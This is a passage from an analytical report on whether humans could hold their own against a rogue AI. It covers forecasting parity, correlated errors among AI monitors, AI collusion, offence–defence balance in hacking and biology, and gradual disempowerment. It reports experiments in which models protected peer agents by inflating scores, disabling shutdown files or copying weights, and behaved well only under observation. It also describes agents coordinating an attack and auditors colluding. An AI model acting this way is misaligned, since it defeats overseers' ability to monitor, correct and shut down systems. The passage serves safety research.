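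The comparison with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had extrapolated since then. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that randomised trials show that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the essay's wording makes the same point about teams.

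Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. It notes that one model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices that the benchmark had shown it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given. A system that repeats the market's price can look like a superforecaster without adding any information to that price. Copying prices would give a rogue AI no advantage over people who can read the same prices.

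In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions. This slightly overstates the evidence, since humans narrowly won the best-matched test. He also describes what remains unsettled, above all conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and experts he spoke to thought it still trailed the top superforecasters.

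Conditional questions matter more than the Cup for an argument about power, because an AI planning to gain influence has to predict what a bank, a rival or a regulator will do if the AI makes a particular move. Forecasting the oil price in September is a different skill, though it is useful to an AI with a trading account.

### Whether biology sets the limit

Even a clear AI win would not show why people had lost. In the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Alexander doubts that human performance marks the upper limit of forecasting, because brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded people for making the most accurate forecasts possible. He adds that someone writing in 1980 would have taken pundits for the upper limit, someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters without tools. He argues similarly that a person who had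 only seen their own village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that they don't think biology fixes human ability. They argue that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could not forecast an election, and that better AI will make people even better forecasters. The limit that chance sets on accuracy can also change, since better polling makes elections more predictable. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as anyone or anything could.

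They are right that Alexander's point about evolution doesn't apply here. His list of past ceilings does, because a better method broke each of those records, and the next one could be a method that needs a great deal of computation. Some forecasters think such a method has arrived. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster used to think hard-to-quantify judgment mattered more, and now thinks people often use it as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do.

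The reply also makes the prediction less definite. If the human team may use only simple tools, as the essay says, the prediction is testable and looks less likely to be true than it did in 2025. If the team may use the best AI available, the prediction is much more likely to be true, but it is hardly about forecasting, because it restates T ≥ A, which is true of any task as long as people defer to the AI when they should.

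Even if the two sides were equally accurate, the AI would have an advantage in a contest because it works faster. A superforecasters' answer can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the forecasting company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. In the week that one human team spends on one question, an AI could answer about a thousand, one after another. People with the same AI could match that pace only by accepting most of its answers without reading them.

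Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. That may well be true, but none of these tournaments compared such a team with the same AI working alone. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. It could test whether the people add anything by letting them use the best AI system and scoring that system separately on the same questions.

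## Whether the AIs on the human side would stay on it

A team can match a rogue AI by deferring to its own AI only if that AI is really working for the team. The parity claim therefore holds only if the team's AI is loyal, meaning that it pursues what its users intend, and independent, meaning that it does not share whatever fault made the other system go rogue.

Most people would rent such an AI rather than build one, choosing among a few leading models from a few developers, who train on much the same public text with similar methods. Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 attack with a model from a different developer than the attackers', but only by luck, because the leading commercial models had refused to help. If a hospital's security ran on the same model as the agents attacking it, the developer could not switch off the attackers without also switching off the hospital's defence, unless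 it could tell the two apart.

Suppose a company has an AI auditor check its purchasing agent's payments, and the agent starts paying a fake supplier. The auditor might miss the fraud by mistake because the same kind of invoice fools both systems, which is a shared error. Training might have given both systems the same unwanted goal, which the auditor conceals, as in deceptive alignment. Or the auditor might have different goals from the agent but keep quiet because it expects something in return. A more capable auditor would make fewer mistakes, but if it were colluding with the agent, its extra ability would make matters worse.

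### Checkers that miss the same things

Suppose three AI checkers watch a network, each misses 10% of attacks, and an alarm from any one of them is enough. If their errors are independent, all three miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If their errors are identical, all three miss the same 10% of attacks, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

Real models fall somewhere between. Researchers measure the overlap in two models' mistakes as a correlation, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known right choice. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

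With that correlation, any two of the imaginary checkers would both miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.0% of the time. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine exactly how often all three miss, but it limits the rate to between 2.1% and 6.0%. The rate can't exceed 6.0% because whenever all three miss, each pair does too. It can't be below 2.1% because each checker misses only 10% of attacks and shares 6.0% with each of the other two, so some of those shared misses must be common to all three.

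| Errors of the three checkers | Attacks that all three miss | Out of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.56 between each pair | 2.1% to 6.0% | 208 to 604 |
| Identical | 10% | 1,000 |

So three checkers as alike as these models would let through at least 20 times as many attacks as simple multiplication would give. The table is only an illustration, because the 0.56 comes from judging answers, not catching intruders. Hossain and colleagues express the same loss by calculating that their three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of cases, built for safety training, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored only 68%.

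Buying AIs from different companies gives defenders only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Defenders will want the most accurate models, so they will tend to end up with models that make similar errors.

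Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. By the same logic, a trick that gets past one company's AI may get past many other companies' AIs, even if each company chose its supplier separately.

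Adding many more models doesn't eliminate the failures they share. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 open-ended maths problems. The best model missed about 16% of them, and all 67 missed the same 17 (5.2%), though a few of those could be mistakes in the answer key. On multiple-choice science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model failed on 10. The open-ended results are more relevant to defending a network, where there is no list of answers to choose from.

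In a test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) explains that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) at 0.77, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

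Some models do fail differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, although the errors of a cluster of other models correlated at 0.90. A defender who happened to choose Claude and Gemini for those tasks would have had two nearly independent checkers. Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models' errors are independent, because suppliers train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the correlation directly and repeating the measurement after every update.

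These figures are all averages over questions not chosen to defeat the models. A rogue AI would choose its methods to defeat them, and if its training was similar to theirs, it could look for shared weaknesses by testing itself. The average miss rate would then matter less than whether all the defenders shared a weakness.

### Copies and hidden goals

Errors are most strongly correlated among copies of a single model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar quality. Retraining a model adds little variety. When Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

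Copies of a model also have the same goals, hidden or not, because they have the same weights. They could coordinate with very little communication, since each copy can usually predict whether the others will keep quiet about a theft by considering what it would do in their place. This is why people who fear a takeover often treat thousands of copies as one opponent. OpenAI's agents did need a message board in July 2026, but that was enough for hundreds of them to attack together.

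There is much less evidence that different companies' models might have the same hidden goal. Shared errors don't prove shared goals, since two honest students with the same bad textbook will make the same mistakes. But similar training could produce similar goals as well as similar mistakes. For example, OpenAI mistakenly rewarded agents for getting around a restriction, and its competitors could easily do the same.

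### Whether different systems would collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can use very capable AI safely without trusting any single system. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which draws on his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that collusion among AIs gets harder as the systems become more numerous, more varied and more opposed in their roles, so that collusion can become a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. He mainly has in mind systems that answer questions and do not act on their own, some of which could check the others' answers.

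The number of systems matters because each additional conspirator might give the plot away. Suppose a rogue AI needs 20 others to stay silent, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the 20 are copies that all decide alike, the chance is 10%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on independence, as the three checkers do, and it is much weaker for a company that runs 20 copies of one model.

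Critics reply that varied systems could cooperate without wanting the same thing. One AI might want to make paperclips and another to prove theorems, but both could do better by taking control from people and dividing the resources than by remaining tools. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes a more theoretical version of this argument, in which AIs think more alike as they reason better, and so can predict one another well enough to cooperate. The paper argues that this version is plausible but unnecessary, because ordinary reasons for an alliance are enough.

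Trust would still be a problem for the conspirators. Suppose each of two AIs values half the world's resources at 50 and its present job at 5. A plot has a 20% chance of success, and both get nothing if it fails. If they trust each other to split the gains, the plot is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to each, so both should join. But if each expects a 50% chance that the other would take everything after a success, the plot is worth 5, the same as staying loyal. It would be worth even less if the other might report the plot for a reward.

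Critics expect highly capable AIs to solve this by working out each other's intentions, perhaps by simulating each other, while people remain unable to. If so, the AIs could trust each other, but humans and AIs could not be sure of one another. Drexler's supporters can answer that nobody has demonstrated this ability. An AI that cared even a little about people would also have a reason to side with them. Neither side has much evidence, but Drexler's proposal has the advantage that people can start on it now by using a variety of AI systems and limiting contact between them.

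### Models that protect other models

Experiments have begun to test whether a model will shield another AI when doing its own job would get that AI shut down, a simpler behavior than conspiracy. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model scored another agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fail, and a failing score meant the agent would be shut down. In others, the model could edit a file that controlled the shutdown, or had to clear a server that held the agent's weights.

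All eight models sometimes protected another agent without being told to, by inflating its score, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights to another machine. They were told only how well they had worked with it before. They protected it more often if it had been cooperative, and the highest rate was 99%.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, ran the main tests on five of the models, 50 times for each combination of model, scenario and type of relationship. The pattern held in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

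The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the models were not siding with AI against people. They may have been showing something like sympathy for a colleague where nobody wanted it. Also, in most scenarios the colleague was merely bad at its job, and a model might treat an agent that was attacking people quite differently.

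For a defender, though, a sympathetic auditor can do as much harm as a treacherous one. The effect of past cooperation is a particular problem, because a deceptive system benefits from cooperating until it acts. In the replication, the reasoning of the model Kimi K2.5 nearly always included a statement that protecting the other agent conflicted with its instructions, followed by a reason for doing it.

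### Loyal AI from the same methods

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that better AI also gets better at detecting deception, but this helps only if the detector is honest and doesn't share the deceiver's blind spots. Their proposal to have simpler systems oversee more capable ones looks better on the second point, because small models seem to make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8.

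The small models were much less accurate, however, choosing correctly only 66% of the time. The mixed group's majority vote was slightly worse than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). Small models might be more useful for raising extra alarms than for voting, if people had time to check the false alarms.

Defenders would still want some capable AI of their own, and if one developer's methods had produced a disloyal system, they would need a reason to trust others made in nearly the same way. Further training might not be enough to provide one. The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training after it had learned to use language. The combined rate of misbehaviour on behalf of other agents changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1. But the rate of copying out another agent's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving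 well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. The training seems to have replaced some obvious misbehaviour with a kind that is harder to detect. One small model is weak evidence about the largest ones, but it is a reason to distrust a developer who reports only that the original fault has gone.

Researchers could get better evidence by first testing what causes disloyalty. They could train pairs of models identically except for the suspected cause and see whether only one becomes disloyal. They could also plant a hidden goal in some models and ask outside auditors to identify which ones. Researchers should also place models meant for defence alongside a friendly colleague that is secretly doing harm, with no hint that this is a test, and count how often the models report the colleague.

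The results would also have to cover enough separately trained models. A million good conversations with one model are evidence about that model, but they can't show how often the same training method would produce a disloyal one. If a developer trained 20 models independently by one method and found all 20 loyal, the chance that the next would be disloyal could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Training a leading model costs so much that no developer is likely to make 20 of them for this test.

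## Attack and defence when both sides have AI

People could still lose to a rogue AI even if they had a loyal AI that was just as good. The parity claim compares the two sides at the same task, as in chess, but attackers and defenders do different tasks, and one may be much easier than the other. For example, someone attacking a hospital's network needs only one way in, while the hospital has to watch every way in.

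The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have the same technology. If the balance favours attack, defenders can still win, but they have to spend more than the attackers. The balance differs from field to field, and AI could shift it in opposite directions in computer security and biology.

### Finding your own flaws first

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can use it to probe their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. They give the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software. Fuzzing means feeding a program many unexpected inputs to see which ones make it fail. The language models helped Google find potential security problems more effectively than traditional methods did.

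Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI has a 90% chance of finding each one. If nobody has fixed anything, an attacker using that AI will find about 90. If the developer runs the AI first and fixes everything it finds, about ten flaws remain. The attacker's AI would find about nine of those if its search were independent of the developer's, but none if both sides used the same model and it always missed the same flaws. Shared blind spots therefore help a developer who searches first, although they are a weakness when several AIs guard one network. The benefit of searching first depends on how many flaws the developer fixes. If the developer finds 90 but fixes only ten, the attacker can still find about 80.

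By 2026, AI was finding serious software flaws in large numbers. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A month later, Anthropic reported that most of the initial partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and that together they had found more than ten thousand.

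These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check the data. Anthropic said it would publish much more once users had widely installed the patches.

Some of the secrecy is justified. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore show an attacker where the flaw is, and users stay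 exposed until they install it.

Companies often take weeks to patch a flaw. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team saw an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public. That is one case, and attackers may usually be slower. But even an attacker who needed a week would have had about five weeks left to use the flaw against a company that took the median 43 days to patch it.

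Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about finding flaws but too quick to assume that defenders will fix them. Their own account of how slowly organisations adopt technology helps to explain why fixes are delayed. A hospital has to check that an update won't disrupt the machines its patients depend on, while a criminal or a rogue AI can attack without anyone's approval. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them and getting fixes written and installed, which suggests it sees the same bottleneck.

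### One breach among a thousand systems

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 separate systems and has a 0.1% chance of getting into each. The chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If defenders halve the flaw rate, and this halves the attacker's chance at each system, the overall chance falls only to 39%. To bring it down to 10%, defenders would have to cut the attacker's chance at every system nearly tenfold, and to reach 1%, about a hundredfold. If AI also lets the attacker make two independent attempts on each system, the overall chance is still 63% after defenders halve the flaw rate.

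The halving still helps, because it cuts the expected number of breaches from one to a half. That reduction matters most if each breach does limited damage, such as the loss of a week's work at a small firm. If a breach of any one system could cause a catastrophe, the 39% chance of at least one breach matters more.

The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. If all 1,000 run the same software with the same flaws, the chance of any breach falls to 0.1%, but a successful attacker gets into all of them. The average number of systems breached is the same in both cases, but identical software makes failures rarer and much larger.

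### What AI attackers could do by 2026

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports results on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

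AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above that trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they were a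 one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It calculates a doubling time of about four months from METR's tests of more general software work.

If the length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year. A defender whose AI is a year behind therefore faces an attacker whose AI can handle tasks eight times as long. The defender's AI might manage a one-hour problem while the attacker's manages a full working day's. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

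| Doubling time | Defender 4 months behind | Defender 7 months behind | Defender 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 8.0 times |

An attacker who can handle tasks eight times as long won't necessarily do eight times as much damage. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools a real company would use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, and it plans to add defenders to its tests. Its estimates for long tasks also rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. However, AISI limited how much text each model could process per task, to keep results comparable over time, and says this understates what the newest models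 can do.

### How long defenders have to prepare

Many defenders will use models weaker than the best ones, but so will many attackers. Companies that run closed models can monitor how people use them and ban those who misuse them. Attackers can avoid these controls by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

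Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months on its general index of AI capability from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

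For hacking, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. A long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

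In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own hacking index to estimate the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again, and both figures are well under a year.

Project Glasswing was meant to make use of that time. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, Anthropic gave it to the programme's launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work. This approach, called staged access, gives chosen defenders a head start. It can also benefit people who never use the model. For example, a hospital is safer if it installs a patched operating system.

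Other companies can shorten the head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April, according to Epoch AI's table of models. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI could still monitor and refuse its users, so the release did not give criminals an unrestricted copy. But Anthropic alone could not decide how long defenders' head start would last.

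Staged access also works better against human criminals than against rogue AI. A criminal with a downloaded model is months behind the best defenders, but a rogue AI could be the world's newest model, which its developer has not yet released. OpenAI had not released the experimental model behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so no defender outside the company could have had a head start on it.

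### Biology, where the fix is slow

Developers can copy a software fix to a billion computers at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and people have to agree to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a little under a year from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and more than a million people had died by then. AI may help to design a vaccine sooner, but the vaccine would still need to be tested and manufactured. A vaccine could therefore take far longer to deploy than a biological attack takes to spread.

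Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop biological attacks earlier, by restricting dangerous materials and equipment and using AI to help screen for dangerous genetic sequences. They argue that terrorists can already find information about bioweapons online, so a defence that works against them now should also work against terrorists with AI. That should hold if the hard part is obtaining the materials, but AI could make a larger difference if the hard part is knowing what to do in the laboratory.

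Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 of them had the internet and leading chatbots without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

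Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The chatbot group also generally got further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

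So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters had predicted higher completion rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the chatbot group. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used models that were more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

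Even so, the trial is a useful check on written tests. AISI finds that models far surpass people with doctorates at answering biology questions, but says that this knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support an experienced researcher can give. The trial also bears on rogue AI, since an AI that couldn't do physical work would have to rely on people, and these novices did the laboratory work poorly. The comparison is imperfect because the novices decided what to ask. An AI with money could pay skilled people who didn't know what they were helping to make, and then screening orders would matter more than the skill of beginners.

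### Barak's argument about relative power

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, expects AI to exceed human abilities in more and more areas within a few years. But in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage it could do would depend on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and Barak thinks it might have ruled the world if it had been sent 200 years into the past. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are so much stronger.

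Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, some of which would go to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. He thinks the world could stay about as orderly as it is now as long as the intelligence working on defence "dominates" the intelligence working on attack. He gives no ratio, but in a comment under the post he compares the defenders' advantage to that of the United States over North Korea, rather than over Russia, which is far more than the parity claim requires.

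Suppose defenders need *k* units of computing power to stop each unit used to attack, and a rogue AI controls a share *a* of the world's computing power. Even if everyone else used all of theirs for defence, they would be safe only if 1 − *a* ≥ *ka*, or *a* ≤ 1/(1 + *k*). To win, the rogue AI would need more than half of the world's computing power if *k* is 1, about 9% if *k* is 10, and about 1% if *k* is 100.

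People would spend only part of their computing power on defence. If they spent a tenth of it and k were 10, a rogue AI with just under 1% of the total could get through their defences. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety work at all times, which makes sense because the result depends heavily on that share. Nobody knows k, and it is probably much larger for an engineered disease than for a break-in.

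Barak accepts that the ratio could favour attackers but thinks it must be finite. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He believes aligned systems, with most of the computing power, would discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare.

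One reader of his post replied that superintelligent AI might produce a century's worth of technology in five years, and that people would need to defend in time against every lethal invention it included. If there were ten such inventions and each defence had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 60%. The reader also pointed out that a defence can be possible in principle when a society is still unable to build it, as with stopping an asteroid in 1825.

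Barak answered that people should be able to hold off rogue systems if the people completely outmatched them, but that he wasn't promising safety. His claim seems plausible for attacks that take a long time and a lot of resources. It is much less reassuring about a weapon that a weak attacker could use once with terrible results, especially if early warning came in weeks and the defence took a year. His argument also requires most powerful AIs to be aligned, and he says nobody yet knows how to make AI follow its instructions as reliably as the highest stakes would require.

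### Resilience or restriction

If safety depends on defenders having far more capable AI than attackers, governments can try to strengthen the defenders or hold back the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening defenders through what they call resilience, which means preparing in advance so that shocks, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, are less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe. They recommend early warning systems, incentives for software developers to use AI defensively, and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers, which they think would help however AI develops. They also favour competition, open releases and making AI widely available for defence.

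They doubt that restriction could work. The knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh surveillance to enforce the limits. They also think restriction would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. And if many products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. This is like the example of the thousand identical systems, where breaches are rare but affect every system.

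People who want to restrict the strongest systems answer that a single attacker may be enough. They can also point out, as AISI does, that once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

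Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack gave supporters of open models a good example. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can make use of an open model much sooner than a hospital can.

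In cybersecurity, delaying wide access by several months may be worthwhile. The median company takes 43 days to patch a critical flaw, so a head start of four to seven months would be enough for most companies, though not the slowest, if developers wrote the patches promptly. After that, wide access would do more good than harm if defenders were fixing flaws faster than attackers could use them. To judge that, the number of Glasswing's ten thousand flaws that people have fixed would be better evidence than the number found. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting these capabilities would be counterproductive, but they add a similar condition, "unless this offense-defense balance changes".

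A few months would help much less in biology, where defenders might need a year to produce a vaccine. That makes the case for restricting the most capable models stronger there, although there is less direct evidence that they help attackers, since the best trial found little benefit for beginners. Governments can screen orders for dangerous genetic material without settling that question, because screening would help against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

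## How people could lose influence without any rogue AI

People could lose most of their influence even if no AI ever lied, stole a password or disobeyed its owner. This could happen if companies, governments and households kept choosing AI over people until hardly anything important depended on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this process and described in detail how it might happen.

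People could lose influence without any rogue AI even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where AI gets its power. Because there would be no attacker, better defences would not obviously help.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. This happens partly because people deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Shops need customers with money, armies need soldiers, governments need taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced, and songs need singers. An institution that badly harms the people it needs will eventually weaken itself.

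Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than their deliberate efforts do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Their example is coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customers have earned wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and for over a century around 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the jobs of the coffee workers and their customers, coffee might still exist, but the customers would have no wages to buy it with.

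Governments that depended on their people have still seized their property and murdered them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this dependence set a limit, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That collapse can take longer than a lifetime, so the protection they fear losing was never very strong.

### When AI does the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, as when a calculator did the arithmetic but a person still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, and they see several reasons for employers to use it instead of people. A rival that uses AI may be cheaper and faster. Copying an AI takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. And if students expect AI to learn a skill before they do, fewer will study it,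 which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and households spend $70 billion of it. Some years later it produces $1,000 billion and households spend $140 billion. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 14%, and most companies now earn their money from other companies that want chips, electricity and land. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

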